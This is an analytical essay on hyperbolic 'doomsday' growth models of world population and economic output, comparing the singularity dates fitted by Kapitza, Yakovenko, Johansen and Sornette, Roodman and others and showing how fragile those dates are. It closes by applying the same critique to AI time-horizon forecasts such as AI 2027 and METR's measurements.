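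Kapitza also thought that connections between populations explained why the slowdown came so quickly. Poor countries began their demographic transitions only about fifty years after rich ones, a very short delay in a history of millions of years, and he compared this to the way linked oscillators fall into step. His curve also predicts that the population triples between t₁ − θ and t₁ + θ, whatever the constants, because the angle goes from π/4 to 3π/4. The demographer Jean-Claude Chesnais had estimated a factor of 2.95 for the world, 2.46 for China and 3.67 for India, but 1.67 for France and 7 for Mexico. Kapitza conceded that these factors depend on when one takes the transition to begin and end. The agreement for the world supports his model, but Chesnais's world figure included people not yet born.

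His most distinctive claim was that resources had never controlled the growth of world population and were not about to end it. He called this the principle of the demographic imperative. He argued that people who ran short of land had always moved or found new methods, and that in rich countries 2 or 3 percent of the population could feed everyone else. He cited an estimate from the Food and Agriculture Organization that the world could feed 20 to 25 billion people, well above his limit. He also pointed out that India has about 30 times as many people as Argentina on an area less than 20 percent larger, so the number of people in a country can't simply reflect what its land could support.

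Kapitza explained population growth by the spread of information rather than by resources. Parents and teachers pass on skills, customs and ideas to the next generation, trade and migration spread them between regions, and N² represents the combined effect. He therefore saw the end of growth as a crisis of values and institutions rather than of food. *Global Population Blow-Up and After* (2006), a report to the Club of Rome, presents his theory. The Club had earlier made the opposite view famous by commissioning *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

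The negative half of this claim has held up. Growth slowed because couples had fewer children, and it did so while food per person was increasing. But hyperbolic growth in the past is no evidence that resources didn't matter then, because the long-run curve looks the same whether food was plentiful or always scarce. In Kremer's model, the population is always at the limit of its food supply, and growth is still hyperbolic because a larger population keeps raising that limit.

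### A description or an explanation?

Kapitza published his first version nearly thirty years after the growth rate peaked. By then the hyperbola had clearly failed, and many smooth curves could match it up to 1960 and bend away afterwards. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, a review of such models, lists hypergeometric and "hyperexponential" functions, sums of several exponential or logistic curves, and logistic curves with a delay. The review calls Kapitza's model the most insightful of these, but objects that his equation is hard to justify and leaves the reasons for the slowdown "obscure".

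Kapitza's answer was that his theory was phenomenological, a physicist's word for a theory that summarizes how a system behaves without deriving that behavior from the parts. He didn't claim to explain growth in detail, and he thought it was a mistake to separate it into births, deaths, incomes and customs, since these all affect one another. The cutoff was also based on national data as well as world totals. In every country that had completed its demographic transition, the growth rate had peaked and then fallen rapidly, so it was reasonable to expect the same of the world.

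The answer is fair but limited, and the experience of individual countries was better evidence than the physics. Sweden's growth had risen and fallen long before 1992, and a forecaster in 1960 could have used this to predict that the hyperbola would fail. But then the prediction rests on the known pattern of the transition, and the arccotangent adds only a shape. A phenomenological theory becomes credible when it predicts new cases correctly. This theory gave the approximate size of the population in 2025 correctly, but it was wrong by a quarter on the yearly increase and by 26 years on the date of the fastest growth, even though that date had already passed.

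Korotayev, Malkov and Daria Khaltourina tried to put a cause into the equations by adding literacy, the share of people who can read, to the two-equation model of population and surplus. Surplus funds schooling, and as literacy rises, population growth slows. When nearly everyone is literate, the population levels off. Unlike θ, literacy can be looked up for each country and compared with birth rates. But according to the review, the surplus in this model grows exponentially forever, while the growth rate of the real surplus peaked and fell at about the same time as the population growth rate.

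Based on that coincidence, the review proposes that the world went through a phase transition between 1960 and 1970, a sudden change of state like the freezing of water, rather than a gradual shift in the balance between long-standing factors. As evidence, it cites the very sharp turnaround in population growth at about 3 billion people and the unusually fast changes in literacy, urbanization and age structure in the same years. The share of Europeans living in the Common Market (later the European Union) also jumped at that time, which the review treats as a rough measure of global integration.

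This is more a suggestion than a model, because the review does not specify which quantity drives the transition or which new property appears, and a test would need both. The sharp turn is also doubtful evidence, because part of the peak in the early 1960s was China's recovery from famine.

### Yakovenko's peak in 2030

Yakovenko's straight-line graph of 1/N against time leads to a different way of removing the infinity. Yakovenko made the line bend upwards before it reaches zero, using a formula that physicists know from quantum mechanics, where two energy levels approach each other and then veer apart:

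1/N = √((t₀ − t)² + θ²) / C, or N = C / √((t₀ − t)² + θ²).

When the remaining time is much longer than θ, the formula is close to the simple hyperbola. At t₀ the square root reaches its minimum, θ, so the population peaks at C/θ and then falls.

Yakovenko modified the formula for the population itself, where Kapitza had modified the yearly increase, and his modelled population declines after its peak instead of levelling off. He fitted data from 1700 to 2023, using World Bank figures for the last 64 years, and got t₀ = 2030, θ = 32 years and a peak of 8.23 billion. His full formula has a further term that matters mainly for the eighteenth century. The curve is nearly symmetrical, so the modelled population returns to its 1998 value of 5.8 billion by 2062.

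Yakovenko rejected Kapitza's curve because of its date. Long before t₁ that curve is a simple hyperbola ending at t₁, so a graph of 1/N should follow a straight line that reaches zero in 2007, or in 2000 in the later version. The recorded points from 1800 to 2000 instead lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030. Kapitza's curve does bend on this graph: with t₁ = 2007, its tangent at 1800 reaches zero in 2013 and its tangent at 1950 reaches zero in 2026, which is why adding θ moved his date from 2027 to 2007. But the data do not bend this way, and Kapitza's population for 1950 is 12 percent too high, so Yakovenko is right about the shape.

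Yakovenko concludes that the data contradict Kapitza's steady rise and are compatible with a peak, but this doesn't show that the population must peak. He compared only two formulas, and Kapitza's is not the only one that levels off. A curve that followed the same hyperbola until the late twentieth century and then flattened at 10 billion could also fit. The population was still growing at the end of the data, so the peak and its date come from the choice of formula.

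The world's population has also already passed Yakovenko's forecast maximum, four years early, and is still rising. The World Bank's count for 2023, the last one in the fit, was 8.06 billion. With about 70 million more people each year, that series would pass the maximum around the end of 2025. The United Nations' figures, which run slightly higher, reached 8.23 billion in the middle of 2025, and the total in November 2026 was about 8.3 billion.

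Yakovenko's curve differs from the actual population by only 1 percent, but its slope is wrong. In 2023 the curve was rising by about 54 million people a year, a quarter less than the actual increase. By 2025 it was rising by 39 million a year, while the world's population was growing by about 70 million. For growth to stop in 2030, yearly births, now about 130 million, would have to fall by nearly half within four years, or deaths would have to double. The world has too many young adults for births to fall that fast, and only a catastrophe would double deaths.

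Yakovenko allows that the peak may come "a decade or two" late, which he considers a tiny delay on the scale of human history. He also notes that the United Nations has been moving its expected peak closer, and that 2030 is roughly compatible with some of the low scenarios. Births have kept falling faster than the United Nations expected, so its date in the 2080s may well be too late. But a peak in the 2080s would come more than fifty years after Yakovenko's, and the two forecasts differ by about 4 billion people in 2062, which is too large a gap to dismiss when planning schools or pensions.

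Like Kapitza, he relates θ to a human lifetime, but he compares the lifetime with 2θ, or 64 years, which is the shortest growth time on his curve. Kapitza compared it with θ itself, at 42 or 45 years. In the actual record, the shortest growth time was about 45 years, when the growth rate peaked in 1963. A human lifetime is vague enough to fit all of these numbers, so the fit does little to support either formula.

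### The last sixty years as a straight line

A third group kept the hyperbola unchanged but had it end in the 1960s. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, worked with growth rates instead of population totals. They plotted the growth time against the calendar year. On this plot a hyperbola becomes a straight line that falls to zero at t₀, so they did not have to guess t₀ in advance.

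They found such a line from about 1680 to 1966, pointing to 2026. The growth time then began to rise along a second straight line, which, extended backward, reaches zero in about 1919. They call this "reversed criticality" and describe the population since 1966 as the tail of a singularity hidden in the past. They therefore place the departure from the curve within a few years of the peak in the growth rate, while Yakovenko, who looks at total population, sees a slowdown only after 2000.

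The second line has a much simpler meaning than its name suggests. A growth rate of 1.1/(t − 1919), the one they fitted, belongs to a population that grows as

N ∝ (t − 1919)^1.1.

A power of 1 would give a straight line, with the same number of people added every year, and 1.1 is close to that. The world added people at a nearly constant pace, averaging 88 million a year in the 1980s, 84 million in the 1990s, 85 million in the 2000s and 87 million in the 2010s. When the number added each year is steady, the percentage growth rate falls as the total rises. The year 1919 is roughly where that straight line, extended backwards, reaches zero people. The actual population that year was nearly 2 billion, neither zero nor infinite.

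Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues concede that the date may be accidental, but connect it with the end of the First World War and the invention of the electronic feedback circuit, links supported only by the coincidence of dates. They also present the population's escape from its singularity as a hopeful model for the growth of artificial intelligence, but do not fit any data on AI.

Their data also need to be treated with care. Growth rates are calculated from differences between neighboring estimates, and the old estimates are too scattered for that. The three authors therefore collected figures from many sources, discarded those they considered gross errors, and smoothed the rest repeatedly until they had 206 points that they could differentiate. Smoothing makes neighboring points agree, so the 206 are not independent observations, and the line before 1950 is straight partly because of the smoothing.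 The three also say that the line is disturbed until about 1790. The turn in the 1960s is much more reliable, since it rests on modern counts and appears without smoothing.

The three approaches differ most in their projections for the rest of the century. In Kapitza's model the population levels off, in Yakovenko's it falls, and under the power law of Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues it grows forever, by slightly more people each year. If the population followed that power law from today's total, it would reach about 13.6 billion in 2086, about 3 billion more than the United Nations expects. But the yearly increase has averaged only about 68 million since 2020, down from 87 million in the decade before, so the population seems to be departing from this power law too.

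## How firmly a fitted curve fixes its own date

Yakovenko arrived at a date of 2030, Kapitza at 2007, and Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues at 2026, all from much the same population record. Von Foerster and his coauthors had given their own date a margin of only ± 5.50 years.

If the population really followed the formula, and each of the 24 estimates missed the true number by an independent random amount, typically 7 percent, another set of 24 estimates would have given a slightly different date. A margin of this kind describes how widely such dates would spread. It does not account for a wrong formula, errors that the estimates share, or a change in the growth law.

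### The exponent moves the date

The growth rate on a hyperbola is k/τ, so in 1958 the fitted curve, with k = 0.99 and 68.9 years left, was growing by 1.44 percent a year. Curves with k = 0.8 and 55.7 years left, or k = 1.2 and 83.5 years left, have the same growth rate. If all three have the same population in 1958, they are almost impossible to tell apart in the 1950s, but the fitted curve reaches infinity in 2027 and the other two in 2013 and 2041.

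The three curves differ noticeably only in the distant past. For the year 1000 they give about 270, 190 and 130 million people. The date of the singularity therefore depends heavily on how many people were alive in the Middle Ages, when nobody counted the world's population.

Later estimates of the ancient and medieval population are higher than the 1960 curve. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, averaged about ten sources and got 281 million for the year 1000, with a range of 254 to 310 million. For the year 1, the sources range from 150 to 300 million, while the 1960 curve gives 95 million. Even if one of the 24 points had caused all of the 7 percent scatter in 1960, it would have been only about a third away from the curve. So the estimates that von Foerster and colleagues used for the earliest years were probably all too low. The margin of ± 5.50 years does not include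 this shared error.

Higher medieval figures lead to a lower exponent and an earlier date. For the years 400 to 1900, Taagepera found k = 0.70 and a singularity in 1980. He chose that range because he thought the population was at an earlier peak around the year 1 and that growth began to fall behind the curve after 1900. His curve is within 5 percent of the averages for most of the period, but it gives 3.2 billion people in 1950, when there were about 2.5 billion.

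The 13 averages that he lists from 400 to 1800 show the trade-off clearly. For each singularity date fixed in advance, the table below gives the best-fitting exponent and the typical gap between the curve and the averages.

| Assumed singularity date | Best exponent (k) | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 0.60 | 7.5% |
| 1950 | 0.65 | 7.2% |
| 2000 | 0.72 | 7.0% |
| 2100 | 0.86 | 7.3% |
| 2200 | 0.99 | 7.7% |

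Moving the date by 280 years changes the gap by less than one percentage point, far too little to choose between the curves when the estimates differ by 10 percent or more.

Johansen and Sornette ran into the same difficulty. They called direct power-law fits "highly degenerate" because many different solutions had almost the same error. They therefore plotted the population against three assumed dates, 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found that a later date fitted recent centuries better but early ones worse. They printed no exponents or measures of fit for these three plots. Yakovenko quotes exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for them, but in Johansen and Sornette's table those exponents are for a world stock-market index, with assumed dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 (correcting an obvious misprint in the last date).

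The trade-off also casts doubt on the margin of ±0.009 that von Foerster and his coauthors gave for the exponent. In Taagepera's averages up to 1960, moving the date by 5.5 years changes the best-fitting exponent by about 0.02, so their margin probably holds only if the date is already known.

### Johansen and Sornette's common date

Johansen and Sornette tried to get a firmer date with more kinds of data and a more flexible curve. They used 18 United Nations figures for world population from the year 0 to 1998, DeLong's estimates of world output, and several stock-market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones index going back to 1790.

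With the date left free, a plain power law gave 2078 for the population, with an exponent of about 1.9. The same kind of fit gave 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P index. The two physicists considered these dates unreliable because the data scatter so widely around the curves. They suspected that part of the scatter was a regular pattern, and added a wave:

N = A + τ^(−k) · [B + C · cos(ω ln τ + φ)]

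The cosine repeats whenever the time left before the singularity shrinks by a certain factor, about 2.7 in Johansen and Sornette's fit, so each wave is about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. Similar waves appear in some models of cracking materials, and Johansen and Sornette had earlier reported them in stock prices before crashes.

Adding the wave moved the date of the population singularity from 2078 to 2056 and cut the typical error by about three quarters. But the formula has seven adjustable constants for 18 data points, and the whole record covers only about three and a half cycles of the wave. A wave can easily fit a few irregularities such as the Black Death. A second solution of the same equation put the singularity in 2079.

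To test the result, Johansen and Sornette repeated the fit after adding or removing points at either end. Removing the earliest points made little difference. Removing the latest ones mattered much more:

| Data end in | Singularity date | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

They set aside the 1970 result as a discrepancy. The remaining dates run from 2043 to 2062, which is the source of their published date of 2052 ± 10. The margin is the spread of seven fits to nearly the same numbers, so it is not a statistical error in the usual sense.

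In the table, the fitted date moved 28 years later while the data advanced by 30 years. If the population had been following one hyperbola, the date would have stayed the same and the years left would have fallen by one each year. The growth rate had stopped rising, so each new fit had to put the singularity at a later date.

The agreement with the economic data is weaker than it looks. For the Dow Jones, they used an even more flexible wave and kept only the five fits whose constants resembled those found in earlier crashes. The best fit gave 2053, but two others with almost the same error gave 2046 and 2067, and the last two gave 2009 and 2007. They never estimated a date for world output. Instead, they graphed it with assumed dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 and found that a power law described it satisfactorily each time.

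Johansen and Sornette do have a good theoretical reason to expect a shared date. In the models they discuss, technology A and capital K feed each other's growth:

dA/dt = bA^θK^β and dK/dt = aA^(1−α)K^α

(Here θ is an exponent, not the cutoff time.) With capital held constant, technology becomes infinite at a finite date only if θ is above 1. When technology and capital can both grow, it is enough for θ + β to be above 1, and both become infinite at the same time. If population is part of the same feedback loop, it becomes infinite then too. In that case, population and the stock market do not give independent estimates of the date, because whatever disturbs one will disturb the other.

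The curves overshot later data. With the printed constants, the population formula gives roughly 13 billion people in 2025, compared with a recorded 8.2 billion. The Dow Jones fit predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it began 2026 at about 48,000.

Johansen and Sornette would not regard the population shortfall as a refutation. They knew that the growth rate had peaked around 1970, and compared this to a spinning coin, which speeds up as it settles until friction stops it. They took the peak as a sign that humanity had already entered the transition to a new regime, which might bring a severe recession, a society based on knowledge instead of material wealth, or the settlement of other planets. They noted that the 80 years between the peak and the predicted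 singularity were only 4 percent of the period they had studied.

Four percent of two thousand years is 80 years, a small error for a historian but most of the period covered by a forecast for the next century. If the change can begin 80 years before the singularity date and the forecast still counts as a success, the date is very little help in predicting when the change will begin.

### Other dates from the same record

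The French scientist André de Cailleux noticed in 1951 that world population fitted a curve of this type. According to Taagepera, the studies from 1958 to 1979 put the singularity between 2005 and 2027, with exponents from 0.74 to 1.

In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner discussed what the equation might mean for civilizations on other planets. Brandon Carter, known for the unrelated doomsday argument, says in *Hominid evolution* (2011) that he found the simple hyperbola before learning of either predecessor. He moved the date from about 2025 to about 2040 and raised the constant C from 200 to 240 billion to match figures up to 2000.

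Carter wrote that no significant departure from the formula was yet clearly observable. But his version of it gives a 2010 population of 8.0 billion, growing by 3.3 percent a year, while the actual population was 7.0 billion, growing by 1.3 percent. In *The World Population Singularity*, Downey found another simple hyperbola by trial and error.

| Source | Data | Formula | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
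| Von Foerster and colleagues | 0–1958 | k = 0.99 | 2027 |
| Von Hoerner | Figures available in the 1970s | k = 1 | about 2025 |
| Johansen and Sornette | 0–1998 | k = 1.9 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette | 0–1998 | k = 1.4, with waves | 2056 |
| Carter | 1750–2000 | k = 1 | about 2040 |
| Taagepera | 400–1900 | k = 0.70 | 1980 |
| Downey | 10,000 BCE to the present | k = 1 | 2100 |
| Yakovenko | 1700–2000 | k = 1 near the end | 2030 |

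These sources all reported a good fit. Most of their dates fall within a few decades of one another, but the full range is nearly 120 years.

### Charlemagne's forecast

Von Foerster and colleagues gave margins of 300 years for a forecast by Charlemagne, 110 for Elizabeth I and 30 for Napoleon. They probably assumed that each ruler already had the formula with its constants. The ruler would then need only the population of the day, because

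τ = (K/N)^(1/k),

and with k close to 1, an error of a quarter in the population becomes an error of about a quarter in the remaining time. That would explain why the margins they gave for Charlemagne and Elizabeth are both about a quarter of the time remaining.

On this reading the claim is fairly accurate. With the 1960 constants and Taagepera's averages for 800, 1600 and 1800, Charlemagne would have predicted 1615, Elizabeth 1949 and Napoleon 2001. These dates miss 2026.87 by about 410, 80 and 26 years, so only Charlemagne's error exceeds his margin. But none of the three could have known the constants, which von Foerster and his coauthors calculated from data running to the 1950s.

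A fairer test uses only the data up to each ruler's own time. The next table does this with Taagepera's averages from 400 onward and extends the test to 2000. The predicted dates come from least-squares fits to the logarithm of the population, one with a simple hyperbola and one with the exponent left free.

| Last year of data | Simple hyperbola (k = 1) | Exponent left free |
|---|---|---|
| 800 (Charlemagne) | 2940 | 1677 (k = 0.46) |
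| 1600 (Elizabeth I) | 2295 | about 2700 (k = 1.4) |
| 1800 (Napoleon) | 2200 | 2005 (k = 0.73) |
| 1900 | 2115 | 1980 (k = 0.71) |
| 1960 | 2067 | 2002 (k = 0.75) |
| 1980 | 2053 | 2007 (k = 0.77) |
| 2000 | 2047 | 2022 (k = 0.84) |

Charlemagne would have had only three data points, which a curve with three constants can match exactly. If the average population estimate for 800 were 230 million instead of 235 million, growth would have been slowing between 400 and 800, and he would have found no singularity. Published estimates for that year range from 220 to 261 million.

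Elizabeth's free fit is almost as uncertain, since any date between 2000 and 3000 leaves a typical gap of 7.2 to 7.7 percent. Napoleon's free fit comes within 22 years of the 1960 date, but this is weak evidence for the claim because the earlier table of assumed dates showed that the same 13 points were compatible with anything from the 1920s to the 2100s. With a simple hyperbola, Napoleon would have missed by more than 170 years.

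The later rows show that the usual margin of error understates the uncertainty in the date. For the free fit to 1960, the scatter of the points gives a range of about 1995 to 2010, similar to the ± 5.50 years in the original article. Forty more years of data moved the date to 2022, well outside that range. After 1900, the simple hyperbola's date keeps getting earlier, while the free fit's date keeps getting later.

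As with Korotayev and Malkov's curves, a close overall fit does not show which formula to trust. *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* reports that a hyperbola accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation in world population from 1000 to 1970. In the fits to 1960 above, the free curve accounts for 99.5 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the population and the simple hyperbola for 98.4 percent, yet their singularity dates are 65 years apart.

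In their teaching module, Smith and Moore told students who repeated the exercise that they had no reason to expect the 1960 paper's date, since they had better figures for the past and newer ones for the present. They added that historical data predict well only while the behavior behind them stays the same.

### When the growth law itself changes

The largest error in a fitted date may come from a change that happens after the curve is fitted. Yakovenko's curve for 10,000 BCE to 1700 puts the singularity in 3130, while the same type of curve fitted to the data after 1700 puts it in 2030. Near the end of the first period, both curves are close to simple hyperbolas, but the constant C drops from about 1,090 billion to 263 billion. Since the yearly increase is N²/C, the population was suddenly growing about four times as fast. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and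 fossil fuels. Even a perfect fit in 1700 would have given a date 1,100 years later than the one suggested by the next three centuries of data.

Researchers disagree about whether such a break occurred. Taagepera's single curve passes through 1700 without one, and his average for that year is within 5 percent of the curve. World output figures are evidence for a break. Roodman fitted his model to output up to 1700 and ran it forward many times with random shocks. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the runs. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high, even when he included all the earlier data. Since 1990, output has been lower than his model predicted.

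Roodman also shows how much luck can matter even when the growth law holds. He started thousands of simulated histories in 10,000 BCE, all with roughly the constants that fit real history. In half of them, output became infinite before 1527 CE. Of the 20 he plotted, one reached infinite output by 3000 BCE, and others had not reached it by 5000 CE. A run of bad harvests or an early invention changes the size of the economy, and every later growth rate depends on that size.

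Starting from 2019, his model gives a date of 2047 ± 16 years, with 95 percent confidence. This margin reflects the uncertainty better than the one from 1960 because it includes future shocks as well as uncertainty in the constants. He points out that it still leaves out the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

### Why so many fits agree

Von Foerster, von Hoerner, Carter, Yakovenko, and Johansen and Sornette all published dates between 2025 and 2056, but this agreement is less impressive than it might seem because the dates were not independent measurements. The forecasts used many of the same reconstructions of the past, and all of them needed a curve that passed through the middle of the twentieth century.

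That requirement nearly fixes the date. Between 1920 and 2000 the world's population mostly grew by 1 to 2 percent a year. On a hyperbola with k near 1, that growth rate puts the singularity 50 to 100 years away. Counted from 1960, the date falls between 2010 and 2060, regardless of how the population changed in the early Middle Ages or whether it would keep following the curve.

The two formulas' dates can move closer together even as the population departs from both curves. In the refits above, the dates were 65 years apart with data to 1960, 46 with data to 1980 and 25 with data to 2000. By 2000, however, the simple hyperbola implied growth of 2.1 percent a year and the other curve 3.8 percent, while the population was growing by 1.3 percent. The dates converged because both curves had to pass near the same recent totals, so the convergence was not evidence for a date in the 2030s.

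Better support would require evidence other than population counts. Johansen and Sornette cite one attempt, in which Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou fitted a curve to a list of 14 economic crises, from the Neolithic to 1975, and got a date of 2080 ± 30. The data are different, but someone had to choose which events to list. Four of the 14 fall between 1830 and 1975, and only two fall before 1000 BCE. The intervals between crises would look much less regular if the list included more of the forgotten ones.

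## When a growth curve can serve as a timing signal

Forecasters use growth curves to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that growth has been speeding up. A stronger one is that this kind of growth must end before the singularity date, t₀. The strongest is that a particular event, such as a crisis or a technological takeoff, will happen near t₀.

The population record supported the claim that growth had been speeding up, since every formula fitted to it showed this, whatever its exponent. It also supported a deadline for that acceleration to end, since the number of people can't be infinite. But nothing in the record pointed to an event in or near 2026. The growth rate had peaked more than sixty years earlier, and by 2026 the world's population was growing by a little under 0.9 percent a year. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*,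 fitted a curve to the United Nations' projections. On their curve, growth falls from 0.88 percent in 2025 to 0.49 percent in 2050 without a break.

A deadline for an event is easy to confuse with the time the event will happen, because both are given as dates. A tenant whose lease ends in December has to move out by then, but the lease alone doesn't show whether she will leave in March.

### The fastest the world could grow

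A forecaster in 1960 could have moved the deadline well ahead of t₀ by asking how fast the world's population could grow at all. On the doomsday curve the growth rate is 0.99/τ, which passes 4 percent a year when

τ = 0.99 / 0.04 ≈ 24.8 years,

or early in 2002. If 4 percent was the most the world could manage, the equation had to fail by then.

National growth rates are comparable to the world's only if they count births minus deaths, because the world as a whole has no immigration. The highest such rates are around 4 percent a year. Kenya came close in about 1980, with roughly 50 births and 12 deaths a year for every thousand people. For the world to grow at 4 percent, the average country would have needed a rate about as high as Kenya's at its peak. United Nations data show that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates grew by more than 10 percent in some years of the 2000s, but nearly all of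 that growth came from immigration.

Kenya's peak came after 1960, but similar evidence was already in print by then. In 1953 the sociologists Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer described the Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America that rejected birth control and accepted modern medicine. Nearly every condition favored their growth. Married women had about ten children each, and the community grew from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, or slightly more than 4 percent a year.

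An approximate ceiling is enough. A ceiling of 3 percent annual growth gives a deadline in late 1993, and a ceiling of 5 percent gives one in early 2007. The deadline is also less sensitive to the exponent than the singularity is. The curves with exponents of 0.8, 0.99 and 1.2 pass 4 percent in 1993, 2002 and 2011, a spread of 18 years, while their singularities are spread over 28 years.

In 1960, someone could have said with some confidence that population growth would leave the curve by about 2002. That forecast would have been correct, and useful because it ruled out the curve's last quarter-century, including all of its most alarming part. But it would have given only an upper limit on the date. The growth rate peaked 39 years before that limit, and the calculation doesn't show whether births would fall or deaths would rise.

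### Four tests from the population record

The simplest lesson is to track the growth rate as well as the level, because world population did not fall below the curve until about thirty years after its growth began to slow.

Finding the slowest link in the mechanism also helps. In Kremer's loop of people, ideas and food, the slowest link is the time a newborn needs to become a parent or an inventor, about twenty years. A harvest takes months, and an idea can cross a continent in a few years. The doomsday equation leaves out the twenty-year delay because it assumes the growth rate responds instantly to population.

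Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed to go once around a feedback loop its generation time. A singularity requires this time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit before the singularity date. If every round takes at least some minimum time, larger gains per round can't produce a singularity. For example, a quantity that adds its own square in every round of fixed length grows faster than any exponential but has no singularity.

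Another test is whether the date stays roughly the same when the same formula is refitted to data that end earlier. Johansen and Sornette's forecast failed this test.

Finally, a forecaster should ask what could end the trend and whether signs of it would appear before the growth curve changed. Smaller families could end the population trend, and by 1960 they were visible in the birth rates of France, Sweden and Japan but not in the world population total.

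### Roodman's 2047 and what followed

World output is a good case for these tests because people still cite Roodman's median date of 2047. The straight line Roodman drew through his data in 2020 puts output at $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, in 1990 dollars. Those two points imply an exponent of about 1.8, so the line's growth rate was about 6.4 percent a year in 2019 and is about 8.5 percent now.

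By the International Monetary Fund's figures, actual growth has averaged about 3 percent a year since 2019, including the pandemic slump and recovery. Output in 2025 was nearly 20 percent higher than in 2019, while the line rises by more than 50 percent over the same period. Six slow years can't refute a model that allows for random shocks. But Roodman had already found that growth since 1990 was lower than his model predicted, and the gap between actual and predicted growth rates is now wider.

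The slowdown may be much older than that. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates the end of hyperbolic growth in world output to around 1950, after which growth slowed and then became exponential. With the constants given in the paper, the hyperbola reaches infinity in 1979.

The predicted date of a singularity in output also appears to retreat as later data are included, much as it did for population. Korotayev and Malkov, with data up to 1973 and an exponent of 2, got a singularity in 2005. Roodman, with data ending 46 years later and a similar exponent, got 2047, a date 42 years later. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different output series and methods.

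Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the same median year. He presents it as an "outside view", a forecast based only on the long historical record, and contrasts it with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. He concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

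The slowest link explains much of the disagreement between those views. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) observes that income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, after ten thousand years of acceleration in world output. He attributes the change to the demographic transition, after which more output no longer led to more people. The fitted curve therefore describes a feedback loop that no longer operates, and it gives little support for the 2047 date unless something restores the loop. The usual candidate, as in Scott Alexander's argument, is AI that can do research.

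### Doublings that take 10 percent less time

Forecasts of AI often start from a different curve. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates the task length at which a given AI model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's time horizon.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others, rested partly on a forecast of when time horizons would be long enough for AI to outperform the best human programmers. In one version of the forecast the horizon doubles at a constant pace. In another, to which the original model gave a 45 percent chance before counting any help from AI in doing the research, each doubling takes about 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the total is

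4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months,

after which the horizon is infinite. This is the general hyperbola again, with k at about 6.6. A doubling always takes a tenth of the remaining time, where on the doomsday curve it takes about half.

The table starts both versions at a horizon of one hour.

| Months elapsed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
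| 12 | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours | 96 hours |
| 30 | 181 hours | 9,100 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours |
| 39 | 861 hours | 35 billion hours |

The date depends almost entirely on the 10 percent. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 80 months, and if each took 20 percent less, after 20 months. Measuring the difference between a first doubling of 4 months and a second of 3.6 would require timing both to within a few days. The starting point doesn't affect the date, so a horizon of one minute would also become infinite after 40 months. The threshold chosen matters little too, since the curve passes 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 27 months and 20,000 hours after 31.

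In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the accelerating curve had little justification and matched METR's past measurements poorly. Lifland had released an updated model eleven days earlier, when most of the critique was already written, and titotal thought it addressed some of the objections but not most. Another forecaster agreed about the curve in a response, *The practical value of flawed models*, and had set the chance of such growth to about zero when trying out the code.

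Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that titotal had found a few mistakes, for which they paid a $500 bounty, but they did not think the criticisms overturned their main conclusions. They defended publishing an imperfect model so that other people could see where the estimates came from and improve on them. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the dispute was about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal's standard was sometimes too strict.

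A poor match with the past is a good reason to distrust a curve, but a better match would not have made the date much more reliable. The doomsday equation had matched two thousand years of population estimates to within about 7 percent, and its date was still unreliable. The more serious weakness was that the date depended on the 10 percent figure, which was chosen by judgment.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and two colleagues later built a replacement, the *AI Futures Model* (2026), which simulates AI research itself, with separate inputs for programming work and for the computing power that experiments need. Its first release put the full automation of programming some years later than the original forecast. This kind of model is better for judging timing because it lets a shortage of one input slow the whole loop, but it also requires guessing many more numbers.

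### What METR's measurements can show

METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave a doubling time of about 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024, so the growth rate has risen along with the horizon itself. Newer data have also moved forecasts earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. At the pace of the whole series, the best horizon nine months later would have been about two and a half hours, but METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 5 hours 20 minutes. On these two tests, the AI curve does much better than population did after 1963.

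But the three doubling times come from overlapping periods, so they can't show that each doubling is shorter than the last. A single switch to a faster but constant growth rate around 2024 would produce much the same numbers, and growth at a constant rate never reaches infinity. Even a steadily rising growth rate doesn't guarantee a singularity, as with the double exponential. In Ord's example, growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent in successive months may follow e^(0.05t²), which is finite on every date. He argues that without strong assumptions about the formula, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity.

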